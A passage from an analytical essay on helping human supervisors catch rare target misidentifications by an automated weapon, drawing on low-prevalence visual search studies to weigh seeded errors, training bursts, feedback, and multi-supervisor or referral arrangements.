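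In the first experiment, people looked for a letter T in visual noise, and seeds probably raised hits more than false alarms. The second experiment used fuzzy discs that imitated tumours and were much harder to tell from the background. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity (d′) was about the same as with double screening. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

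They compared using seeds with adding a second reader, though, so their experiments cannot show how a lone reader performs with seeds compared to without them. An armed force with one supervisor per weapon would face that choice. The experiments also had only seven pairs of readers in one condition and 13 single readers in the other.

Seeds thus seem to produce extra catches with few extra false alarms when a target is easy to recognise once someone has looked at it, but extra catches come with extra false alarms when the target is hard to tell from harmless things. Many misidentifications will be of the harder sort, because the weapon also failed to tell the difference. Seeds can still be worthwhile, since a supervisor who demands too much evidence before objecting ought to object more often, even if some of the extra vetoes are wrong.

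### How many seeds to insert

If a weapon carries out N real engagements and makes m real errors, the number of seeds needed to reach an experienced prevalence of π is:

seeds = (π × N − m) / (1 − π)

In the example, 200 seeds work out to one per working day. The supervisor then reviews 10,200 engagements, of which 210 (2.1%) contain errors. Raising that share to 10% would take 1,100 seeds, or five or six a day.

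The signal detection model suggests how to choose between such numbers. Suppose a supervisor always gives the answer that is more likely to be right, without considering which mistake does more harm. Without seeds, this supervisor almost never objects. Seeds raise the odds that any given engagement is an error, and raising those odds has the same effect on the best criterion as raising the cost of a miss. If a miss is really R times as bad as a wrong veto, the armed force can make the supervisor act accordingly by inserting:

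seeds = real errors × (R − 1)

A ratio of 100 to 1 requires 990 seeds (10 × 99). The table shows what happens to the ten real errors if the supervisor has a d′ of 2. The last column counts a wrong veto as 1 and a miss as 100.

| Seeds | Experienced prevalence | Share of errors that are real | Real errors caught, out of 10 | Wrong vetoes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 993 |
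| 200 | 2.1% | 4.8% | 1.8 | 17 | 841 |
| 990 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 4.4 | 157 | 717 |
| 1,100 | 10% | 0.9% | 4.6 | 179 | 718 |
| 9,980 | 50% | 0.1% | 8.4 | 1,585 | 1,744 |

With 990 seeds, the supervisor does exactly as well as one who perfectly weighs the harm of each mistake, but with 9,980 the supervisor would do more harm than good by this measure. For a missile-defence weapon whose two mistakes are equally harmful, R is 1 and the formula gives zero seeds. Adding seeds would mainly teach this kind of supervisor to stop shots that the ship needs.

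Real supervisors will not follow the model exactly. Some already treat a wrong attack as worse than a lost shot, and seeds could make them stop too many engagements. If a supervisor with a d′ of 2 already used the right ratio of 100 to 1 and then treated 200 seeds as real errors, they would catch 9.1 misidentifications but stop 2,645 correct engagements, more than a quarter of the total. Others may hardly react to the seeds. The soldiers in the target-marking experiment by Reiner and colleagues adjusted to the odds less than they should have.

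An armed force could therefore start with about one seed a day and track the supervisor's wrong vetoes, which are common enough to count. At a d′ of 2 and a ratio of 100 to 1, the best supervisor vetoes about 1.6% of correct engagements. If the actual rate is well below that and sensitivity is as assumed, the supervisor is too reluctant to veto, and more seeds may help. If the rate is well above 1.6%, the armed force should use fewer seeds.

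Experiments offer little guidance at such low error rates. Becker and colleagues started from a prevalence of 10% for each target, which is 100 times the rate in the example, and Epping and colleagues started from 20%. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the students given scattered seeds saw two for every real target. The supervisor would see 20 seeds for every real error if 200 seeds were used, and 110 if 1,100 were used.

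At those ratios, a supervisor who notices a misidentification has good reason to think it is a test. With 200 seeds, the chance that a given error is real is under 5%. This does no harm if the supervisor vetoes the error anyway. But if a supervisor who would otherwise catch 4.4 real errors dismisses a quarter of them as tests, they would catch only 3.3. The seeds would then have to make up that loss before they improved detection overall.

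Chen and Howe's experiments are somewhat reassuring, because hits still seemed to rise when observers saw about 18 seeds for every real target. But those observers had no reason to dismiss a test, since they had come only to be tested. Supervisors should probably have a single veto button for tests and real errors, because a separate "this is a test" button would encourage them to press it when the weapon had misidentified a real bus.

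### How closely seeds should resemble real errors

The second experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that seeds must look like the errors they are meant to help people find. Chen and Howe describe an earlier finding by Wolfe and colleagues that suggests the same. People found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

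Wilkinson's listeners benefited most from artificial signals that differed from the real ones, which seems to contradict this. But they heard one tone at a time and had nothing to search, so the artificial signals could not have helped by directing their attention to the right place. Unusual sounds may simply have kept them alert. Almost any seed might do the same for supervisors on a long, quiet watch, but they are likely to learn which details to check only from seeds that resemble real errors.

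The best seeds would be the weapon's own past errors, but a trial of 10,000 engagements produces only ten, and a supervisor who kept seeing the same ten pictures would soon memorise them. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which practice at screening bags made people better at identifying targets, but part of the improvement applied only to the pictures they had practised on. An armed force will therefore have to stage or simulate most of its seeds, for example by parking school buses and tractors on a test range and filming them through the weapon's own sensors in different weather.

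Supervisors may also learn to spot simulated pictures instead of misidentifications, for example if the pictures are slightly too sharp or always show the same stretch of desert. They would then do very well on seeded errors but no better on real ones. Staff can check for this by mixing in simulated pictures that the weapon has labelled correctly. If supervisors veto those too, they are reacting to signs that the pictures are simulated.

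Seeds should not be too easy either, or supervisors may learn to glance at each picture and move on.

Seeds can include only errors that someone has foreseen. If they cover only tractors and buses, they may not help a supervisor notice when the weapon misidentifies a man with a spade. They could even make that error harder to catch, since the students in the eye-tracking experiment looked first at items that resembled the common seeds. In the second experiment, students did slightly worse at finding the letter that never appeared in seeds, though chance could easily explain the difference.

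Becker and colleagues suggest that varied seeds might help people find anything in a broad category. For instance, seeding guns, knives and bombs might improve detection of weapons in general. The equivalent category for a supervisor would be "anything that doesn't match its label", which is much vaguer than "weapons", and we can't tell from the experiments with letters whether people can learn to look for it. Until someone has tested this, spreading 200 seeds a year over 20 kinds of error seems wiser than using 100 pictures each of two kinds. But each kind would then appear only ten times a year, and in the experiments the benefit was larger when a kind appeared more often.

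### Feedback, and whether to tell supervisors

Becker and colleagues recommend giving immediate feedback on seeds, especially when someone misses one. Without feedback, their students missed about 30% of the seeds, and a seed that nobody notices cannot make errors seem more common. Feedback also appeared to help with the letter that occurred in only a fifth of the seeds. Students improved on it only with feedback, although this evidence is weak.

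Vigilance researchers agree that feedback helps but are less sure why. Diaz and Hancock, in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, distinguish its value as information from its value as motivation. If feedback helps by informing, a supervisor who missed a seed needs to see on the screen the row of windows that showed the "troop carrier" was a bus, whereas a running score might work as well if feedback helps by motivating. Showing the windows is safer because it also tells the supervisor that they missed something.

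Supervisors should get feedback only after seeded errors. Feedback on every engagement, even if it were possible, would keep reminding them how rare errors are.

Feedback also makes secrecy impossible, because the message "this was a test" reveals that there are tests. Seeding could be kept secret without feedback, but it would mislead supervisors about the weapon. With 200 seeds, they would see an error about once in every 49 engagements and might conclude that the weapon was 20 times worse than it is. They might then refuse to use it in an emergency. If they later discovered the seeding, they would have reason to doubt anything else their commanders told them about the weapon.

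Chen and Howe told their observers that they had added targets to raise prevalence, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. The observers' criterion shifted anyway. This is a little surprising, since a logical observer who cared only about the real images would have ignored the seeded ones. Perhaps people set their criterion more by what they see than by what they are told. They may also have wanted to do well on every image, including the seeded ones.

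A supervisor of a real weapon has more reason to tell seeds from real cases, so telling supervisors about the seeds could weaken their effect. Grading supervisors on the seeds should counteract that, for the same reason that prizes may have influenced DiagnosUs users. Commanders can tell supervisors that seeds exist, roughly how many there are and how often the weapon really errs, but should not reveal when the next seed will come.

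### Keeping seeds apart from real attacks

A seeded error in a weapon's controls could kill someone if the software confused it with a real engagement, whereas a fictitious gun in an airport X-ray can at worst delay a traveller. No armed force appears to have published a procedure for preventing such confusion, but several requirements follow from how seeding works.

Approving a seed must never fire anything, because supervisors will mistakenly approve many of them. Seeds would be safer on a separate computer that can draw on the supervisor's screen but has no connection to the firing circuit. Sending the approval down the usual path to the weapon and relying on software to discard it would be unsafe. The weapon would fire only on an approval that carries the identification number of an engagement the weapon itself had proposed.

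Vetoes need the same protection. Suppose a real missile replaces a seed on the screen just as the supervisor presses the veto button. If the system applies the veto to whatever is now on the screen, it stops a shot the supervisor wanted. The system must therefore apply each answer to the picture that was on the screen when the supervisor began to respond, and it should ignore button presses for a moment after a new picture appears.

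Airports insert an image of a fictitious threat into the X-ray of a real bag. If a weapon's display superimposed a school bus on a real troop carrier in the same way, it would hide the real target during the test. Seeds should therefore be complete, separate engagements that appear between real ones. If the weapon proposes a real engagement during a seed, the seed must disappear at once, and the supervisor must be able to see that it has gone. Any feedback on a seed must disappear in the same way. Three seconds of feedback did no harm in a psychology laboratory, but a crew under missile attack may have less than a minute to decide.

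Seeded errors must also appear only on the supervisor's own screen. Air-defence crews share information about aircraft with other units, and another battery could act on a fictitious track if it received one.

Seeding errors is harder when the weapon fires unless someone stops it. If the supervisor does nothing, a real engagement ends in a launch and usually an explosion, while a seeded error ends in neither. This difference reveals the seeded error only afterwards, when feedback would have revealed it anyway. But for a few seconds the supervisor may believe that the weapon has failed to fire and start to deal with a fault that does not exist. The message that it was a test therefore has to appear at the moment the weapon would have fired.

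The simplest precaution is to switch seeding off during an attack. Supervisors would then know that any error they saw was real, so they would not dismiss it as a test. But errors would become rare again when catching them mattered most. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off over a few dozen trials. A crew that saw seeded errors all morning might therefore keep some of the benefit through a short attack in the afternoon, but probably not through a long one.

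## How to train supervisors to expect and recognise rare errors

Training takes place away from the weapon, so nobody can confuse a practice error with a real attack. It can make supervisors expect errors more often, which relaxes their decision criterion, or it can help them recognise errors, which raises their sensitivity (d′).

Relaxing the criterion leads to more wrong vetoes, but improving recognition need not. If missing a misidentification is 100 times as bad as a wrong veto, the supervisor in the example, with a d′ of 2 and the best criterion, catches 4.4 of the ten misidentifications. Training that raised d′ to 2.4 would increase this to 6.0 without adding wrong vetoes.

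### Bursts of frequent errors

Wolfe and colleagues made the best-known attempt to reduce misses of rare targets in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Their observers searched realistic X-ray images of luggage and missed 46% of targets when 2% of the images contained one, compared with 20% when half did. The researchers tried seven remedies, including having two people search together, forcing people to slow down, adding common targets to the rare ones, and putting several targets in one display.

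According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one method in the 2007 experiments raised detection. People searched long series with few targets and no feedback, interrupted by short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, estimate the size of the effect at 1.62 standard deviations, which is very large. But false alarms also rose and sensitivity did not, so the bursts had made people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognising one. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, also credit the 2007 experiments with reducing misses by having two people search the same display, so the bursts may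 not have been the only success.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tried the method on 125 airport security officers. The officers first checked several series of X-rayed bags with few threats and no feedback. In the next series, half of the bags contained a threat and the officers got feedback. When threats became rare again, the officers detected more of them than they had at first and were still more willing to report one. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, by Hopkin, says there were three series with few threats, then one with many, then a last one with few. Because the last series came after four others, practice may explain part of the better detection, though it would hardly explain why officers became more willing to report a threat. The benefit was shown to last for only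 one series of bags, which is much shorter than a month of shifts.

Feedback seems essential to this training. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people judge whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, in blocks of 80. When they got feedback, people were more willing to answer "melanoma" after a block with 50% melanomas and less willing after a block with 20%. Blocks without feedback had no significant influence on the next one. Seeds (planted targets) spread through live work may be different, since students in an earlier experiment caught more rare letters with seeds even without feedback.

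Feedback probably changes what people expect more than how well they see. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, 25 observers identified cells correctly 68.6% of the time with feedback and 66.8% without it, a difference that was not reliable.

A burst, like too many seeds, could also lead supervisors to stop too many correct engagements. A supervisor with a d′ of 2 who began a shift still expecting half of the weapon's identifications to be wrong might stop about eight of their 50 engagements that day, even though the weapon had identified nearly all of those eight targets correctly. The effect of a burst fades, which limits this problem.

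### Exaggerated feedback

Researchers can also make targets seem more common by falsely telling people they have missed some. In an experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2012), people searched for letters, and on 20% of the displays without a target, the computer told them they had missed one. They then found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms. They also earned points for correct answers and lost points for mistakes, which may have contributed.

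Kunar and colleagues tested exaggerated feedback without such rewards. They had 60 people untrained in reading mammograms search 500 mammograms for cancer, which was present in 4% of them. Four times during the task, one group read that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but raised more false alarms. They also took longer to answer "absent", so they probably searched more thoroughly. The two groups did not differ reliably in sensitivity, the ability to tell mammograms with a cancer from those without. A third group, who read that they were doing slightly better than average, performed much like the group without feedback.

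In a further experiment, Kunar and colleagues tried to prevent the extra false alarms by also telling people that they were raising too many. These people still raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, and they no longer had reliably fewer misses.

An armed force that copied this method would tell supervisors they had approved attacks on the wrong targets when they had not. Some would believe they had helped to kill civilians. That seems unacceptable to me, even if it prevented a few real errors. Lying about practice errors would be less cruel, but it would still leave commanders with supervisors who did not know how accurate they were.

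The effect also may not last. Kunar and colleagues chose plausible figures and do not know whether people would believe larger exaggerations. Participants told they were doing badly also reported less effort and motivation than the other groups. A supervisor who tried harder every month and kept getting the same poor score might well give up.

Trainers have little need to lie anyway. Even a supervisor who applies the best criterion may miss more than half of the weapon's errors, so a true score on seeded errors would probably be alarming enough.

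Trainers can also tell supervisors, truthfully, why the task matters. In another experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 20 people read a neutral description of breast screening, while 20 others read a more emotional text about the harm from wrong diagnoses and the lives that better screening could save. The second group missed fewer cancers without a detectable rise in false alarms, though a modest rise could have gone unnoticed in such small groups. Weapons supervisors presumably already know that lives are at stake, so a similar text may help them less. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped people searching for letters but not those searching for cancers.

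### Practice at recognising errors

Supervisors need practice at telling errors from correct identifications to raise their sensitivity. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004) had 16 young adults search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives. Each session contained 300 images, a fifth of them with a knife, and people got feedback after every answer. Each person searched for the same four knives for four sessions. The share of knives they found rose from 71% to 80%, while false alarms stayed at 4–5%.

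Eye-tracking showed that after practice people recognised 89% of the knives they looked at, up from 77%, although they looked at the knives no more often. This improvement is encouraging because recognition is the skill a supervisor of a marked object needs most.

In a fifth session, McCarley and colleagues replaced the knives with four of a different shape. People found 76% of them, so a little over half of the improvement carried over. The group averages imply that practice raised d′ by about 0.4 for familiar knives and 0.3 for unfamiliar ones. A supervisor who started with a d′ of 2, made the same gains and used the best criterion for 100-to-1 costs would catch 6.0 of ten familiar errors, or about 5.4 of ten unfamiliar ones. But misidentifications vary far more than knives do, so less of the practice may carry over.

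Practice does not always reduce misses. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), ten novices searched 2,000 scans of lungs for three kinds of abnormality. They missed about 5% of the abnormalities throughout. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from 3.2 in the first 500 scans to 4.1 in the last 500 only because their false alarms fell from 9% to 2%. A similar gain would still help a supervisor, because someone who made fewer wrong vetoes could start to veto on weaker evidence.

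Ten radiologists did the same task and remained better than the novices to the end. The radiologists missed 1.5% of cancers, which appeared in 2% of the scans, but 4.3% of cases of a usually harmless abnormality that appeared in 40%. Nakashima and colleagues think that knowing which abnormalities were serious helped protect the radiologists from the low-prevalence effect. If so, supervisors should learn which misidentifications would do the most harm as well as which are most likely. The evidence is limited, though, because half the scans contained some abnormality, so abnormalities as a whole were not rare.

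Armed forces have little reason to buy eye-trackers to show supervisors which parts of a picture they have neglected, because this kind of feedback has not reliably improved searches for rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested it in four experiments. In the first, students searched crowded "Where's Waldo?" scenes in which each part stayed grey until they looked at it. They found 76% of the Waldos, compared with 65% for students without this help. In the second, the computer greyed out the parts that students had already looked at. These students found only 53%, compared with 66% without the greying, and returned less often to parts they had already seen. Neither method improved searches for letters.

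An armed force can also choose whom to train. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports on 141 students who searched for a letter that appeared in 50% of displays in one task and 10% in the other. Their scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.67. A short test in which errors are common might therefore help identify people who will be good at finding rare ones, though it would leave more than half of the variation in rare-target scores unexplained.

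### Practice with a machine that makes mistakes

The experiment in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) came closer to the supervisor's job than those on luggage, lungs and letters, because participants had to decide whether to trust a machine. They ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, with a computer that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the computer give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the relevant data before accepting a diagnosis, but they still did not check everything they needed to rule out a mistake.

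Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, tested whether experience with one kind of failure helps with another. They trained 45 people on a similar simulation, with a computer that was always right, one that overlooked faults, or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with overlooked faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Training also led the groups to trust the computer to different degrees, but these differences disappeared during the test.

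A wrong diagnosis is much like a misidentification, since in both cases the machine gives a definite but false answer. Supervisors should therefore practise on false identifications. Drills in which the weapon loses its target or fails to fire may teach them that it can break down, but not to question its identifications. The differences in trust faded, which is also a reason to repeat the training.

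### Learning what correct identifications look like

Supervisors cannot practise spotting errors that no one has foreseen. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) tested a way round this problem in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* by teaching people to recognise ordinary, harmless objects, in the hope that anything dangerous would stand out as unfamiliar.

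In the first experiment, 60 novices each sorted 196 X-ray images of single objects into categories, with feedback. One group sorted only threats, another only safe items, and a third an equal number of each. Everyone then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a threat that had not appeared in training.

| Training | Threats found | Safe bags stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 |
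| Safe items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 |

People who had studied only safe items were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than people trained on threats, but they found fewer threats because they were more reluctant to call a bag dangerous. The equal-variance model predicts that the group trained on threats would have found a little under half of the threats if they had been equally reluctant, stopping only 15% of safe bags.

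Some safe items appeared in both the training and the test, which could have favoured people trained on safe items. But in bags with at most one of these items, they still had a d′ of 1.34, against 0.81 for people trained on threats.

In a fourth experiment, one group received both kinds of training over two days, while another spent the same amount of time mostly judging whole bags with feedback. When objects overlapped little, the group with combined training found 81% of threats and the other group found 74%, with about the same rate of false alarms. When objects overlapped heavily, both groups found fewer than half of the threats. Each group had only 16 people, and the overall difference in d′ was too uncertain to be considered reliable.

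A supervisor's ordinary case is a correct identification, so targetless training would mean studying hundreds of real troop carriers and missile launchers through the weapon's own sensors, from every angle and in all weather. A supervisor who knows exactly how a launcher looks from behind might notice the error when the weapon identifies a tractor and plough as one, even if no trainer had thought of tractors. Supervisors would also keep learning on the job, because 9,990 of the 10,000 engagements in the example are correct identifications.

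This is the most promising kind of training for unforeseen errors, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a knife does not usually look like a hairdryer, whereas a misidentified object looked enough like a real target for the weapon to mistake it for one. Second, an enemy may camouflage a launcher, or damage may change its outline, so a supervisor who objects to everything unfamiliar will veto shots at real targets.

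The experiment also gives a reason not to use targetless training alone. People trained only on safe items leaned towards answering "safe", and supervisors who rarely see an error already lean towards approving. Including examples of errors should reduce that bias, as including threats did in the experiment, while keeping most of the gain in d′.

### A schedule for a weapon crew

The schedule below is for crews whose strikes can wait, or whose commanders consider attacking the wrong target much worse than missing a chance to fire. No experiment has tested the schedule as a whole.

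| When | What supervisors practise | Evidence | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first live shift | Four sessions of about 300 pictures, with many correct identifications, varied errors, and feedback | Practice and targetless training improved the recognition of threats in luggage | That recognition of a weapon's errors improves as much |
| Before every shift | 40 simulated engagements, half of them wrong, with feedback after each | Bursts made airport officers readier to report rare threats | The number of engagements and the daily repetition |
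| Every month | New pictures, including a kind of error the crew has not practised on | Practice carried over only partly to unfamiliar knives | The monthly interval |
| After a software update, or a move to new terrain or a new season | The initial sessions again, with new pictures | Image-recognition systems make more errors in unfamiliar conditions | That retraining prepares supervisors for these errors |

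At ten seconds per picture and three seconds of feedback, the practice before a shift would take about nine minutes. It should end with a clear break so that nobody mistakes the first real engagement for another exercise. Supervisors should also be reminded how often the weapon actually errs.

The daily schedule for repeating the burst is a guess based on Chen and Howe's statement that its effect wears off over a few dozen trials. A supervisor who handles 50 engagements a day would reach that number within one shift. If the effect wears off with time instead, it might be gone by lunch even on a quiet day, and a second burst halfway through the shift would make sense.

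A burst with errors in 50% of the pictures has better support than a gentler one with 20%. In Wolfe's melanoma experiment, people became stricter about what they called a melanoma after a block with 20% melanomas and feedback. They could also take part in blocks with 50%, so 20% may have seemed low to them. It might seem high to a supervisor used to 0.1%. Until someone tests this, trainers can use the 50% burst and shorten it if supervisors veto too much afterwards.

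Missile-defence crews whose two kinds of mistake do equal harm should skip the bursts, but they can still benefit from practice at recognising errors.

A drop in wrong vetoes is the best sign that the effect of a burst has worn off. A supervisor who should make about four a week has about a 2% chance of making none in a given week, so a week without any suggests that their criterion for vetoing has become too strict. Faster approvals are a weaker sign, because people can also speed up as they improve. In McCarley and colleagues' study, observers took 3.9 seconds to clear a safe bag in their first session and 2.1 seconds in their fourth, yet they found more knives.

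Trainers can also use the practice before each shift to check whether a supervisor is getting worse at recognising errors. Someone with a d′ of 2 and no bias should catch about 17 of the 20 errors in a burst. They would catch 12 or fewer by chance about once in 100 bursts, or roughly twice in a working year, so the trainer should repeat the test before drawing any conclusion. If the supervisor does badly again and also stops more correct engagements than usual, they need more practice at recognition, and further bursts alone are unlikely to help.

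## How to change the supervisor's task so that fewer errors slip through

After training, one person still looks at every engagement and answers yes or no. An armed force can change this task by asking a different question, adding supervisors, or sending them only some of the engagements. It can also change who does the work and what they gain from doing it well.

Most of these changes lead to more wrong vetoes or take more time. The baseline is the supervisor from the earlier tables, who has a d′ of 2, uses the best criterion when a missed error is 100 times as bad as a wrong veto, and catches 4.4 of the ten errors with 157 wrong vetoes. Reviewing all 10,000 engagements at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours.

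### Asking a different question

Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, changed only the instructions. In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, they tested "similarity search", in which people pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target is there. Ordinary instructions produced a strong low-prevalence effect, but the researchers could not detect the effect with similarity search, although the displays were just as hard and nobody had training. This is plausibly because people who never answer "absent" cannot get into the habit of giving that answer early.

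But a supervisor eventually has to approve or veto. Gillies and Kosovicheva added such a decision in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*. People searched for a T among shapes that were nearly Ts and clicked on the most T-like one. Some then had to say whether it was a true T, and they were less likely to accept a true T when true Ts were rare. Road videos gave the same result. People who clicked on the most hazardous place located the hazards whether these were rare or common, but the low-prevalence effect returned when they had to say whether a driver would need to respond.

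Similarity search therefore seems to help people find the target without making them more willing to report it as a target. This limits its value to a supervisor, who mostly has to decide whether an object the weapon has already found is a target. A modified version might still improve the inspection. Before approving, the supervisor would click on the detail that fits the weapon's label worst, such as the plough behind the supposed missile launcher. This would add a second or two to each engagement, and the supervisor could still find a reason to dismiss the plough.

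When strikes can wait, the supervisor could compare identifications instead of answering yes or no to each one. Each day, the supervisor could pick the most doubtful of 50 pending identifications, and a drone would take a closer look at it. In the signal detection model, a supervisor with a d′ of 2 would pick out a misidentification in such a batch about 42% of the time, catching 4.2 of the ten errors over 200 days. That is nearly as many as with the best criterion, and the supervisor wouldn't have to decide how much evidence is enough. The other 196 closer looks would take time, but no targets would be lost as long as the enemy didn't move. Real supervisors may do worse than the model because comparing 50 pictures is harder than judging one. Nobody appears to have tested the idea.

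A key for taking back the last answer is worth having too, but it only recovers slips that the supervisor notices in time.

### Adding supervisors

Studies have given conflicting results on whether two people miss fewer targets than one. Accounts of the 2007 luggage experiments disagree about whether pairs did better than people working alone. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) reports that pairs missed significantly fewer cancers than single readers in a laboratory mammogram task by Kunar and others. It also describes an experiment by Menneer and others in which people who each looked for a different kind of target missed fewer rare ones than people who each looked for everything. Two weapon supervisors could similarly split the job, with one checking for civilian vehicles and the other for friendly forces.

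The benefit also depends on how supervisors combine their answers. Epping and colleagues' reanalysis of two experiments shows how a vote can go wrong. In both, Vanderbilt University students classified blood cells as cancerous or harmless. In one experiment, a group judged 12 blocks of 80 images. They knew that a tenth of the images showed cancerous cells, and they got no feedback. On average, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

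Epping and colleagues then created artificial crowds by randomly drawing seven people's answers to an image and taking the majority answer. At 10% prevalence, these majorities missed more cancerous cells than individuals did, and misses rose as the crowd grew from one person to seven. In the other experiment, where prevalence was 25%, majorities did better than individuals.

Majority voting exaggerates whatever most people tend to do. If each person recognises a target with probability p, a majority of three recognises it with probability:

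p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three supervisors miss errors independently, a majority vote is less likely to catch an error than one supervisor alone whenever each supervisor's chance of catching it is below 50%. The students' chance was 48.9%, so three of them voting by majority would miss about 52% of errors. If any one of the three could veto, an error would get through only when all three missed it, which would happen 13% of the time (0.511³).

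Wrong vetoes move in the opposite direction. The table compares several rules for supervisors who have a d′ of 2 and judge independently. Each supervisor uses the criterion that is best for a lone supervisor, unless the row gives a different one. The cost column again counts a wrong veto as 1 and a miss as 100.

| Rule | Errors caught, out of 10 | Wrong vetoes | Total cost | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
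| One supervisor | 4.4 | 157 | 717 | 28 |
| Two, either can veto | 6.9 | 312 | 626 | 56 |
| Three, any can veto | 8.2 | 465 | 640 | 83 |
| Three, majority vote | 4.1 | 7 | 597 | 83 |
| Three, majority vote, each with a more lenient criterion | 7.7 | 120 | 354 | 83 |
| Two, with a third reviewing their vetoes | 6.3 | 85 | 455 | 56 |

Letting any one of three supervisors veto an engagement catches nearly twice as many errors as a single supervisor does, but it triples the wrong vetoes. When missed errors and wrong vetoes are weighed together, the third person is not worth adding. A majority vote catches slightly fewer errors than one person but almost eliminates wrong vetoes, so each supervisor can object more often. If each stopped about 6.5% of correct engagements instead of 1.6%, the majority would catch 7.7 errors with fewer wrong vetoes than a lone supervisor makes.

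This row has the best result in the table, but it may be the hardest to achieve. When errors are rare, people want more evidence before they object, and these supervisors would have to keep objecting on weaker evidence while their colleagues overruled most of their objections. Seeded errors or practice bursts might help. If supervisors object too rarely and nobody can change that, a single veto is the safer rule wherever a wrong attack is much worse than a lost shot. It is a poor rule for missile defence, because any one of three people could stop a shot that the ship needs.

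In the last row, two supervisors review every engagement and a third reviews only those they stop. They stop about 320, of which roughly 2% are real misidentifications, compared with 0.1% of all engagements, so the third supervisor can reasonably uphold a veto on much weaker evidence. This adds less than an hour of work, but each stopped shot has to wait for another decision.

All these figures assume that supervisors judge independently, but supervisors who look at the same blurred picture will not. Suppose that a quarter of the misidentifications look exactly like real targets to everybody. If each person still misses 51.1% overall, three people with a veto each would together miss 28% instead of 13%. Adding one supervisor with a colour camera or a map may therefore catch more misidentifications than adding two with the same thermal image. Supervisors should also answer separately, because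 seeing a colleague approve an engagement gives the second supervisor another reason to approve it, which makes the second answer a weaker check.

### Sending only the doubtful cases

A weapon can act alone when its confidence is high and refer the other engagements to a supervisor. Suppose it refers 200 of the 10,000 engagements and these contain six of the ten errors. Errors then make up 3% of the engagements the supervisor reviews, 30 times the original rate of 0.1%. The weapon makes the other four errors with high confidence, so no supervisor reviews them.

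| Arrangement | Errors caught, out of 10 | Wrong vetoes | Total cost | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor reviews everything, unsorted | 4.4 | 157 | 717 | 28 |
| Supervisor reviews only the 200 | 5.6 | 64 | 500 | 0.6 |
| Weapon holds fire on the 200, no supervisor | 6.0 | 194 | 594 | 0 |
| Supervisor reviews everything, with the 200 marked | 6.7 | 110 | 436 | 28 |

Referral catches more errors than unsorted review, produces fewer wrong vetoes and gives the supervisor a fiftieth of the work. But most of the improvement comes from the weapon's ability to detect when its identification is uncertain. A weapon that held fire on all 200 referred engagements would catch more errors than either arrangement. The supervisor's main contribution is to approve about 130 correct shots per 10,000 engagements that such a weapon would withhold, but this also lets through one error in every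 30,000 engagements.

That contribution could easily disappear. Cases in which a weapon's identification is doubtful may be hard for people too. If the supervisor's d′ is only 1 for these cases, the best policy is to stop nearly three-quarters of the correct engagements, which is hardly better than holding fire on everything. An overly strict supervisor would do damage. A prevalence of 3% is still low enough to produce the low-prevalence effect. With the criterion that Fleck and Mitroff's observers used at 2% prevalence, the supervisor would catch only 2.1 errors. Referred engagements should therefore go ahead only if the supervisor can point to something that confirms the target.

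Reviewing the remaining 9,800 engagements would catch about one more error, but it would also add 46 wrong vetoes and take some 27 hours of work. Many people would accept that if the error might kill a busload of civilians. The last row assumes that the supervisor uses a separate criterion for marked and unmarked cases. People do respond to such information. Ishibashi and Kita (2014), in *Probability cueing influences miss rate and decision criterion in visual searches*, found that cues about the likelihood of a target changed people's miss rates, their criterion and how long they took to answer "absent". But supervisors may treat the lack of a mark as proof that the weapon is right.

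The case for referral is strongest when each engagement leaves little time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the limit on human review as:

V × L ≤ C

Reviewers can properly review every item only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. Beyond this limit, some items go unreviewed or all of them get less scrutiny. Naito offers the formula as an untested hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average.

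A supervisor who needs ten seconds to review an engagement can review six a minute. If 20 drones attack in that minute, reviewing them all leaves three seconds for each. A weapon that referred only 2% of its engagements to the supervisor would usually refer none of the 20. But uncertain cases tend to cluster, as errors do. If smoke made half of the drones hard to identify, the weapon would refer ten, and the supervisor would have time for six. The weapon would need a rule for the rest, and neither firing nor holding fire is safe in every situation.

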